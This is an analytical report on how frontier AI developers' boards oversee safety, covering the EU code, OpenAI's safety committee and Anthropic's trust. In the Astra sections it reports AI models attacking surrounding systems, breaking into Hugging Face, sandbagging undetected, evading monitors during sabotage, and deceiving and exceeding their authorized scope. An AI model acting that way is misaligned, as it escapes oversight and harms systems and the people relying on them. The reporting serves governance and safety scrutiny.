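Independent experts wrote the code to help companies comply with the EU AI Act, and the EU published it in July 2025. A company that signs can show that it complies by following the code, which means less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and prove it some other way.

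As of April 2026, the Commission listed 28 signatories to the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta was not on the list. The safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models, so most of the 28 probably have nothing to do under it.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models through its AI Office. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (2026) explains that the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and request corrective measures. The office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the safety questions covered security, independent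 evaluations and the monitoring of released models, and it doesn't mention any questions about boards. A company risks a fine if it gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, which could include describing a board committee that exists only on paper.

### Four responsibilities

The safety chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* contains ten commitments. The eighth concerns responsibility inside the company, and its Measure 8.1 divides the work into four parts.

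| Responsibility | What it involves | Who holds it in the code's model arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk | A board committee, such as risk or audit, or another suitable independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, and the managers below them |
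| Support and monitoring | Helping the risk owners, checking their work and conducting risk assessments | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who doesn't also run research or products |
| Assurance | Telling the board or independent body whether the processes and safeguards are adequate | For example, a chief audit executive with an internal audit team or its equivalent |

This is the three lines model with the board above it. The code uses the term "management body" because European countries organise their boards differently. Some have one board that both runs the company and supervises its executives, while others split these functions. In an American company, the body "in its supervisory function" is roughly the board of directors, and the body "in its executive function" is roughly the chief executive and other top officers.

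Signatories must assign all four responsibilities, but they don't have to follow the model arrangement. A company that follows it, to the extent appropriate for its risks, is presumed to comply with the measure. Any other company must divide the responsibilities among its board, executives, operational teams and assurance providers in a way that suits its structure. The code qualifies "internal and external assurance providers" with "if available", so a company without an internal audit team doesn't have to create one, but it must still make somebody responsible for internal assurance.

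Another gap is that the code lets a "suitable independent body" replace a board committee but doesn't define the term beyond giving councils and boards as examples. A council of the executives who own the risks could hardly count as independent. It is less clear whether a council of senior safety staff who report to those executives would count. Small and medium-sized companies can make one director primarily responsible for oversight.

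The measure repeatedly uses the word "appropriate", which the code defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through best practice or something better. This definition gives companies less freedom than the word seems to, because skipping a safeguard for convenience would not meet it.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, is a legal analysis of the commitment. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, where the Commission found the greatest need for clarification, and includes a checklist for companies. It also considers *effet utile*, a principle of EU law under which a rule should be read so that it has a practical effect. Under that principle, a board committee that had formal responsibility for oversight but never received any information would be hard to defend.

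### Resources and risk culture

Measure 8.2 requires the management body to oversee how the company allocates resources to the people with these responsibilities. Those people must have enough staff, money, computing power and access to information for the risks involved. Computing power matters because safety testers may need the same chips as the teams building the next model. The oversight duty is firmer than the one in Measure 8.1 because the company can't assign it to another independent body.

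Measure 8.3 requires companies to promote a "healthy risk culture" and to ensure that the people managing systemic risk take a "reasoned and balanced approach" to it. The code gives examples of what this might look like:

- leaders explain the safety framework to staff
- people can challenge decisions about risk
- safety staff have enough independence, and incentives that discourage excessive risk
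- anonymous surveys show that employees feel comfortable raising concerns and know how to do so
- employees use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on their reports
- the company tells its workers about its whistleblower policy every year
- nobody retaliates against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe is true

Because these are only examples, a company could leave out the survey and still comply. The ban on retaliation is also only an example, although a separate EU law protects whistleblowers. California's channel for employees' warnings is narrower, but the law requires it.

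### What reaches the board, and how often

The only information Commitment 8 requires the company to give the board, or the body that replaces it, is assurance that its risk processes and safeguards are adequate. Gomez and colleagues interpret this as a duty to report the results of risk assessments, but the text doesn't require that. It doesn't mention test scores, overdue repairs or staff objections, and it sets no reporting interval. The invented company's auditor could write to the board once a year that the processes were adequate, and the directors might never learn that two repairs were late.

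The chapter does set deadlines for reports to the AI Office. A company must send the office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one is due in less than a month, or the model is no riskier than one already judged safe. The company must send a first incident report within five days of learning that a model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, or within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. As in California, a regulator could therefore learn of an incident before the company has to tell its directors.

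The code already requires an assessment that would suit the board well. At least every 12 months after releasing a model, a company must assess whether its safety framework is still adequate and whether the company has followed it. The assessment has to list each departure from the framework, explain it and include a plan to prevent others. But the code suggests board approval of this assessment only for small and medium-sized companies, where the directors are supposed to review the risk processes "periodically". It has no equivalent instruction for the largest developers, which pose the greatest risks. They presumably have auditors to do this work, but that doesn't guarantee that the board will get a regular report.

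A signatory must get the required internal approvals for its framework before it releases a model, but it can choose who gives them. The framework must explain how the company divides responsibility for systemic risk, and the AI Office receives an unredacted copy. The office can therefore see whether the company has involved its board, even if the public summary leaves this out.

The code requires signatories to keep track of their "key decisions" on systemic risk and show them to the AI Office on request. Martino Lena overlooks this requirement in arguing that developers don't have to disclose the judgments behind their safety claims, such as when to stop testing, as decisions. The records could show whether directors took part in a release decision, although the code doesn't require the company to show the records to the directors.

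### What companies' frameworks promised

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the research group SaferAI, shows that most companies had promised little about their boards. It covers the 12 companies that published safety frameworks after pledging to do so at a 2024 summit in Seoul. The researchers scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, from 0% if the company didn't mention a practice to 100% if its description was exemplary. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may" do something.

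| What the study scored | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Whole framework | Anthropic, 34% | Cohere, 8% |
| All governance criteria | Anthropic, 49% | Cohere, 7% |
| Board risk committee | OpenAI and Naver, 90% | Nine companies, 10% or less |
| Executive risk officer | Anthropic, 75% | Eight companies, 0% |
| Risk reports to senior management and the board | Anthropic and OpenAI, 75% | Cohere and xAI, 0% |
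| Internal audit | Microsoft, 50% | Seven companies, 0% |

The results for Naver, a South Korean internet company, show why a board committee isn't enough. Its framework gives the board or its risk committee the final decision on risks, but it scored only 10% for reporting to leadership. The framework barely describes how directors will get the information they need to make those decisions.

Amazon scored 50% for reporting because its testers must tell the head of model development, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers about any result above a danger threshold. This rule escalates results to executives but doesn't require periodic reports. G42 also scored 50%, for its six-monthly test reports. Of the four companies whose reporting promises the study quotes, only G42 set a fixed interval, but it wasn't on the April list of signatories.

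A company that copied the best governance promise on each criterion would score 75%, while the median company scored 20%. Most developers could therefore promise much more about governance by adopting promises other companies have already made.

SaferAI was not a fully neutral judge. It helped write G42's framework, which came third overall, and it disclosed this in the study. Siméon Campos and Henry Papadatos, who co-wrote the study, also helped write the risk-management proposal that the criteria came from. The scores also involve judgment, although two other researchers reviewed them and the group published its reasoning.

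More importantly, the study scored documents rather than conduct. A strong reporting system would score badly if the company hadn't documented it, and good promises would earn a high score even if the company broke them. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without the usual document describing the model, although its framework had promised to share test results. The scores also don't show whether a company complies with the EU code, because the AI Office may receive a fuller framework than the public does.

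Some scores are also out of date. The study assessed Anthropic's policy from May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026. SaferAI doesn't appear to have published a later edition, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) considered evidence up to June 3, 2026. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks, though these sometimes lacked truly independent audits and a clear statement of who makes decisions. That suggests some progress since SaferAI's study, but the two groups used different methods, so their findings aren't directly comparable.

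### Using internal audit to comply

Seven of the 12 frameworks didn't mention internal audit, so many companies would need a new way to provide the assurance the code requires. Gomez and colleagues propose an internal audit team and rate its costs as high, medium or low.

Audits of the models themselves cost the most because they need scarce specialists, secure access and repeated tests, and they can delay a release. Audits of the surrounding systems cost less, and governance audits are the cheapest. Governance audits alone would probably not satisfy the code, which requires assurance about the company's safeguards as well as its procedures.

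A company also has to decide who does the auditing. Employees know its systems and can keep sensitive data inside the company, but an internal team takes longer to assemble, and outsiders may dismiss its findings because the company is auditing itself. An outside firm can start sooner but would need access to some of the company's most dangerous secrets. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal audit chief who brings in outside specialists when necessary. The British bank Monzo started with fully outsourced audit in 2018, then shared the work with outsiders, and by 2024 did most of it in-house. An AI company could do the same, though it has more to lose than Monzo did from a leak while the work is fully outsourced.

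In most industries, auditors examine high-risk areas about once a year, but AI risks can change much faster. In August 2025 Anthropic reported cyberattacks in which people using its model were still closely directing operations. By November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work. Quarterly audits would keep up better, but they would take engineers and safety staff away from other work, so Gomez and colleagues would use them only in the riskiest areas and after serious incidents. They also suggest unscheduled reviews of a single problem, which take six to eight weeks, short enough to finish between major releases but far too slow for an emergency.

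Finally, auditors need evidence, some of which is dangerous to share. Policies and organisation charts are fairly safe to hand over, but they show only what a company intends to do. Interviews and incident records show whether staff do it, and auditors need technical logs and test results to check the models. Companies can limit the danger by restricting how much auditors see and for how long. OpenAI did this when it let the safety group Apollo Research examine its models' private reasoning. Gomez and colleagues say that if a company still withholds technical evidence, its auditors should give the board only limited assurance and explain what they couldn't check.

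## OpenAI's board and its safety committee

SaferAI gave OpenAI the joint highest score for its promise of a board risk committee. The company created that committee six months after its directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors didn't need investors' approval because a nonprofit controlled OpenAI. But almost all the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

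### What the directors said they had not been told

Helen Toner, one of the three, gave her account in May 2024 on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. According to Fortune (2024), she said that for years Altman had made the board's job very difficult by withholding information, misrepresenting events at the company and sometimes lying outright.

Her best-known example is the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, which she said the directors learned about on Twitter. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research preview, and its managers may not have expected it to matter much. If so, the omission was more innocent, but it is also a reason not to let managers decide what the board needs to hear. Boeing's directors also depended on managers to decide what to tell them about aircraft safety.

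Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* quotes two further examples. Toner said Altman had not told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while he claimed to have no financial interest in the company. She also said he had several times given directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, which made it "basically impossible" for them to know how well those processes worked. This last claim is the most serious for risk reporting, because directors who aren't told about a launch will soon read about it in the news, but they have no outside source on how well internal safety checks work.

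Bret Taylor, who became chair of the board after the crisis, responded for OpenAI. He was "disappointed that Ms. Toner continues to revisit these issues", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter*. He also cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed former directors and executives. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust. It found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him. It also found that product safety concerns had not driven the decision.

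That finding doesn't contradict Toner. Directors can dismiss someone for misleading them without believing that any product is dangerous, and the published summary doesn't cover whether the board had received accurate information about the safety processes.

In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever said he had written a 52-page memo about Altman for the independent directors in 2023, when he was both a director and OpenAI's chief scientist. In the memo, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Much of the evidence came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and Sutskever acknowledged that he had not verified some of it himself. He had kept the memo from Altman because he feared that Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

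The testimony supports Toner's claim that the distrust extended to senior executives. It is weaker evidence for the individual accusations, because many were secondhand. It also shows how concerns reached OpenAI's board without a regular reporting channel. One director collected screenshots from a colleague and passed them on in secret, so nobody checked the allegations before the board acted. An internal auditor, or a committee with the right to question staff, could have done so months earlier.

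### The Safety and Security Committee

In May 2024 the board formed a Safety and Security Committee of four directors: Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. Its task was to make recommendations to the full board on critical safety decisions (OpenAI, 2024), so at this stage the chief executive was helping to advise the board on whether his own company was being careful enough. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined the committee in June.

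Altman left the committee in September 2024, when the board made it independent. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, stayed on with Nakasone and Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. The committee also gained the authority, along with the full board, to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

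OpenAI said that company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major model releases. It also promised regular reports on technical assessments and on monitoring after release, but did not say how often. The timing of the main briefings therefore depends on the release schedule, and the leaders who give them are the people who want to release the model.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, describes the committee's role in an ordinary decision. An internal Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides. The committee can review that decision and demand reports from management, and the board can reverse it, but the directors have to notice a reason to intervene.

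A right to demand reports is useful, and Toner's board might have benefited from one, but directors have to know what to ask for. If a briefing left out an evaluation that went badly, the committee would have to suspect that the evaluation existed before requesting the results.

### The conditions attached to the restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI had first proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, negotiated an arrangement in which the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes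 review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the company's charter to suspend, on safety and security issues, the usual duty of a public benefit corporation's directors to balance competing interests. On those issues, directors must consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The same rule applies to members of the safety committee.

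Not for Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed OpenAI's restructuring plans, calls this rule the most important of the 20 concessions the two states secured. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise the campaign, called the rule and the committee's power to halt releases two "silver linings", according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*.

The rule has limits. An executive can argue that releasing a model early serves the mission, because the revenue pays for safety research or because a less careful competitor would otherwise lead the field. A director who accepts that argument has considered only the mission, yet reaches the conclusion shareholders wanted. The rule also applies only to "safety and security issues", so directors may never apply it to a launch date that managers present as a matter of product scheduling. And it binds only directors, and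 many of the executives who run tests and write briefings are not directors.

The other conditions put the committee outside the company whose products it reviews. It is a committee of the Foundation's board, and its chair can't be a director of the company. It can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when the Preparedness Framework would allow the release. This power matters because frameworks cover only the dangers their authors foresaw. The Foundation must notify California's attorney general in advance of any material change to the committee's authority, and a San Francisco court can hear disputes over the agreement.

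The memorandum also requires a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The phrase could mean that every major release needs the committee's consent, or only that the committee can object. The difference matters because a right to object would let a release go ahead when a busy committee had barely read about it, whereas consent requires a decision. The memorandum says the right should match the practice before the restructuring, but it doesn't describe that practice. OpenAI has to send the contract to California's attorney general, but the memorandum doesn't require the company to publish it.

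It is also unclear whether the committee can stop a training run. It oversees both the development and release of OpenAI's models, but the documents' example of its strongest power is halting a release. A model that can attack computer networks may be dangerous while it is still in training. "Mitigation measures" could reasonably include stopping a training run, though the agreement would be clearer if it said so.

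### What the chair is entitled to see

Kolter is allowed to attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He receives everything the company regularly shares with its directors and anything else it gives them about safety and security. This makes it harder for executives to tell the company's board one thing and the safety committee another.

But Kolter's entitlement depends on what the company's directors receive. If management sent them the invented company's report, with its sentence "All models are below threshold", he would receive the same sentence. The conditions don't specify which test results, overdue repairs or staff objections must reach the committee, or how often it must receive reports. They are more specific about meetings with California's attorney general, who can meet senior company managers every quarter and members of the Foundation's mission and strategy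 committee twice a year. Neither arrangement includes the safety committee.

Under a less noticed clause, the company must give the Foundation reasonable access to its research, models and employees if the Foundation needs them for its mission. If the two disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides. The clause covers support for the nonprofit's work in general and is not written as a right of inspection. But overseeing safety is part of that work, so the committee has a good argument that it can question a researcher directly or ask an outside expert to test a model. If it did this routinely, it would depend much less on management's briefings.

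The conditions also required the Foundation to appoint more directors from outside the company's board. Delaware's called for at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, who did not sit on the company's board within a year of the restructuring. In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to its board. He also joined the safety committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. His appointment appears to meet Delaware's condition. California's may be stricter, because it calls for one "current" Foundation director besides Kolter to serve only on the Foundation's board, and Christiano was not a director when OpenAI signed the agreement.

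His expertise probably matters more than the count. Directors without a technical background may not realise that a hacking test was too easy or that a model recognised it as a test. Kolter and Christiano can spot these problems if they see how the company ran the test.

### Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's leaders made a series of decisions in the summer and autumn of 2026 that a safety committee might be expected to influence.

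| Date in 2026 | Decision | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 | Slow the development and release of Astra | OpenAI could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability |
| By August 18 | Pause some frontier training for two weeks | Training systems needed stronger isolation and monitoring |
| August 28 | Restart a large training run | New safety and security requirements were in place |
| September 3 | Release GPT-6 Astra, with limited access to its hacking skills | Safeguards had reduced the risk enough |
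| Late September | Halt some advanced training again | Further security problems |
| September 28 | Shelve GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope |

Critical is the highest danger level in the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches it in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and exploit them without human help. The framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The committee therefore didn't need to use its power to go beyond the framework. A White House official confirmed that OpenAI had told the administration about the delay.

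The training pause followed the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Astra was not involved, but the company held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra until the end of August. In the same month OpenAI began rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the extra computing cost of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Spending that much is the kind of decision a board should have a view on.

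OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which covers events up to the eve of the release, describes the tests, the pause, the restart and the company's belief that its safeguards were sufficient, but it doesn't mention the committee or the board. Neither does OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release. Amelia Glaese, a vice-president, presented the Critical finding to reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). These accounts show that the White House knew about the delay, but not whether the committee approved the release, asked for changes, or was only told about it.

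Executives also explained why the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model was more persistent on hard tasks but did not meet the standard for doing only what it was authorized to do or for telling users clearly what it had done. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* notes that OpenAI confirmed the decision a day before its annual developers' conference, when a new model would have been most welcome. Neither article mentions a role for the committee.

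The closest thing to an official description is OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, which discusses the training pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra. It says that the internal advisory group may review the company's risk determinations and that the committee may oversee them. That wording leaves open whether either body did so in these cases. At most, the evidence shows that executives announced and defended all of these decisions, and that the committee had the authority to overrule at least those about releases.

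### What the committee needed to know about Astra

OpenAI's published results show how much depends on the way management presents a model. Some were very reassuring. The company used the hardest tasks from the evaluation in the Hugging Face incident to test whether a model would attack surrounding systems instead of solving its assigned problem. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of runs in one version of the test, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of harmful requests in a set of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for Sol.

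A director should also ask about the other 8.5%, or roughly one attempt in 12. OpenAI has further filters for those attempts, but their strength has to be measured separately. The company also found that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. When testers told Astra to perform badly on purpose, it could do so without detection, and it could sometimes evade internal monitors while committing sabotage. To its credit, OpenAI disclosed these weaknesses prominently on the day of the release.

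On September 9, six days after the release, OpenAI added other caveats to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its technical account of the model. It clarified which alignment tests it had built after training and how the test based on Hugging Face related to that training. It also expanded its discussion of limitations, warning that an absence of observed failures doesn't prove that a model is reliable in other settings.

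This affects how much weight the zero deserves, because a model trained on similar situations may have learned to pass that kind of test without becoming safer elsewhere. The committee may have had a full explanation before the release, since companies often give directors more information than they publish. But if it saw only the version the public saw on September 3, it judged the result without some of the context that OpenAI soon thought readers needed.

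### Whether the committee has real power

On paper, the committee is much stronger than the board that dismissed Altman. That board's main power was to remove the chief executive, and using it nearly destroyed the company. The committee can instead delay a single model, and investors' losses are not a legal reason against doing so. Two attorneys general negotiated the committee's authority and can object if OpenAI weakens that authority. Executives who know that the committee can stop a release may also prepare more carefully or withdraw a weak model themselves, in which case the public would not see the committee's influence.

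Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee can request delays until the company has put certain safeguards in place. But he cited confidentiality in declining to say whether it had ever halted a release, according to Fortune (2025). The committee has good reasons to keep security discussions private, but it could reveal how often it had required a delay without disclosing the flaw behind it.

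Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The events of 2026 don't settle the argument. The clearest proof of the committee's power would be a refusal to release a model that OpenAI's executives wanted to release. The public never saw such a case, because the executives themselves held Astra back and shelved its successor.

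The stronger criticism is that the directors get their briefings from management. Since a reorganisation in July 2026, the safety department has reported to Glaese, whose enlarged role covers both research and safety, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said this would give safety engineers an earlier say in model design and launch decisions. It probably will, and they may learn of problems sooner, but their manager now also has a stake in the research they are supposed to challenge. The EU code's model arrangement separates doing the research from challenging it.

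OpenAI has not shown that its new internal audit team covers model safety, so the committee may have no employee whose job is to tell it when a briefing is wrong. The embedded assessors OpenAI announced in November could provide some independent checking of those briefings if they report to the committee as well as to management.

*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which models learn by trial and error. Ideally this would be a safety case, an organised, evidence-based argument about the risk of continuing. If OpenAI's safety committee received each document with staff objections attached, it could examine the risk before the danger arose instead of waiting for a briefing near the launch.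 OpenAI is still writing the framework for these documents. If it promised in its published safety framework to send them to the committee, California's SB 53 would make that promise binding.

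## Anthropic's trust, risk officer and risk reports

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, relies on a trust that chooses some of its directors and on two executives who approve its risk assessments and then inform the directors. OpenAI instead gives a board committee the power to halt a release.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. It owns one special share, which pays nothing but lets it elect directors. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, the trust should help ensure that the company balances profit against its public purpose of responsibly developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

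### The trustees

The trust has five trustees. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, is the chair. Richard Fontaine is a national security expert, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is a former justice of the California Supreme Court. Ben Bernanke, who led the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, joined in July 2026. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist and former dean of science, followed on October 21, CNA reported.

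The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) writes in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. This prevents investors from installing friendly trustees, but it also prevents any outsider from replacing a complacent group. As of early October 2026, neither the trust agreement nor a related voting agreement had been published. The voting agreement might oblige the trust to appoint directors in certain ways, loops noted.

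The prospectus lists AI safety first among the trustees' areas of expertise, but Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". None of the five trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety, which supports his view. Stubbs has spent his career judging experimental evidence, which should help him question a weak test, but the trust has no safety researcher like Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's committee.

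### Whether the trust controls the board

The trust could at first elect a minority of directors, and its share was set to grow to a majority. In May 2025 it appointed Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, to the board. Shah cited Hastings's leadership experience, philanthropy and commitment to addressing AI's effects on society, according to Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025).

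By October 2026 the trust could elect four of the seven directors. But one of those four seats had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. So for several months the trust's appointees, even voting together, could not have outvoted the other directors on most questions.

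Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, with a new voting structure. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the trust still elects four of the seven directors. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press article, gives an important detail about the fourth of these directors.

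| Who fills the seat | Before the listing | After the listing |
|---|---|---|
| The trust alone | 4 (one vacant) | 3 |
| Shareholders | 3 | 3, with the founders holding 50.1% of the votes |
| The trust, if the board's nominating committee consents | 0 | 1 |

Anthropic's seven co-founders are expected to control the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires this committee to be independent, but it exempts companies with a controlling shareholder. Anthropic used that exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). She is a co-founder and the chief executive's sister.

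The seventh director may hold the deciding vote, and will have to be acceptable to both the trust and the founders. The committee must also consent to that director's removal. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that trustees who disagree with the directors "may not be able to remove a majority". The trust can't dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. Only the board can do that, and the trust would need the votes of its own three directors and the seventh.

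Public investors can't change these arrangements, because they can't outvote the founders. Before the listing, the company's charter had no clause that let shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's special share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of shareholders. loops presumed that the unpublished trust agreement gave a large majority of shareholders some way to dissolve the trust.

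Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The new structure gives employees a class of stock that lets them vote only on certain matters, probably including whether to overrule the trust. If so, the founders could overrule the trust that is supposed to check their decisions, as long as employees agreed.

The trust will gain power once most of the founders have left and their special share lapses. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point. Until then, the founders limit the trust's power while making the decisions it was created to check.

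### How a risk finding reaches the board

Anthropic first published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Under the versions in force from October 2024, staff wrote one report on what a model could do and another on its safeguards. They sent both to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. These two decided whether to proceed and then informed the board and the trust.

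Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, replaced those documents with Risk Reports. A Risk Report covers every model Anthropic has released to the public, along with any model used inside the company that poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those in earlier reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, describes how a report moves through the company:

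1. Specialists assess the risks and write a draft.
2. Colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and decide what to do about the model.
4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the trust.

The directors still usually hear about a decision only after the executives have made it, but they also receive the internal feedback. If the safety researcher at the invented company had raised her objection during the second step, the directors would have received it along with management's conclusion.

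The board and the trust must approve the report themselves in one situation, when a "marginal risk" argument plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. Suppose a model could help with cyberattacks and its safeguards are imperfect. The company might argue that releasing it adds little danger because criminals can already use a rival's equally capable model. The argument can be correct, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that if several companies measure their risks against one another's, they could all lower their standards. Requiring the directors' approval is a sensible precaution, but someone must first decide whether the argument played a major role. The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include interpreting the policy, so that decision may fall to an executive who wants to proceed.

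### How soon directors find out

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report can describe the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so a model released just after that date might not appear in a report for about seven months. To shorten the gap, Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. The policy doesn't require anyone to send these analyses to the directors, though they could read them online.

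Anthropic (2026) explains that version 3.2 of its policy, from April 2026, formalized regular briefings for the trustees, which now cover model training, test results and safeguards. The policy does not require similar briefings for the directors, even though they, unlike the trustees, have the legal authority to stop a release. Directors may well get such briefings anyway, but adding them to the policy would be easy.

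The board gets a quarterly update on employees' reports that the company may have broken the policy, whether or not an investigation confirmed them. If the company confirms a report that involves a material safety risk, it must notify the board promptly. This goes further than California's SB 53, which has no rule for urgent cases. But the requirement applies only after the company has investigated, so a slow investigation would delay the warning until the next quarterly update.

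These promises may also be harder to enforce than they look. Anthropic describes the policy as voluntary and addresses SB 53's requirements in separate documents. Unless those documents also promise to tell the board about serious violations, failing to do so would probably not break SB 53's rule that companies follow their frameworks.

### Outside review

An outside review is required only if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits information a reader would need to judge the risk. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls the first condition a very high bar. A model meets that condition if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has plausibly helped double the pace of AI progress.

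Since version 3.2, the trust has been able to request an outside review of any Risk Report, and the reviewers need its approval. This may be its most useful power over risk reporting, because it gives the trustees information that management didn't write. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and Anthropic will ask them to publish their findings, including any disagreement with the company.

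The timing of the reviews is less helpful to the board. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so their criticism could arrive 37 days after the directors learned of the decision. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, and may later require this.

### The dropped pledge to pause

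The original policy implicitly required Anthropic to pause training temporarily if its models advanced faster than its safety measures, according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment. Anthropic argues that if one developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do research on the most advanced models. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

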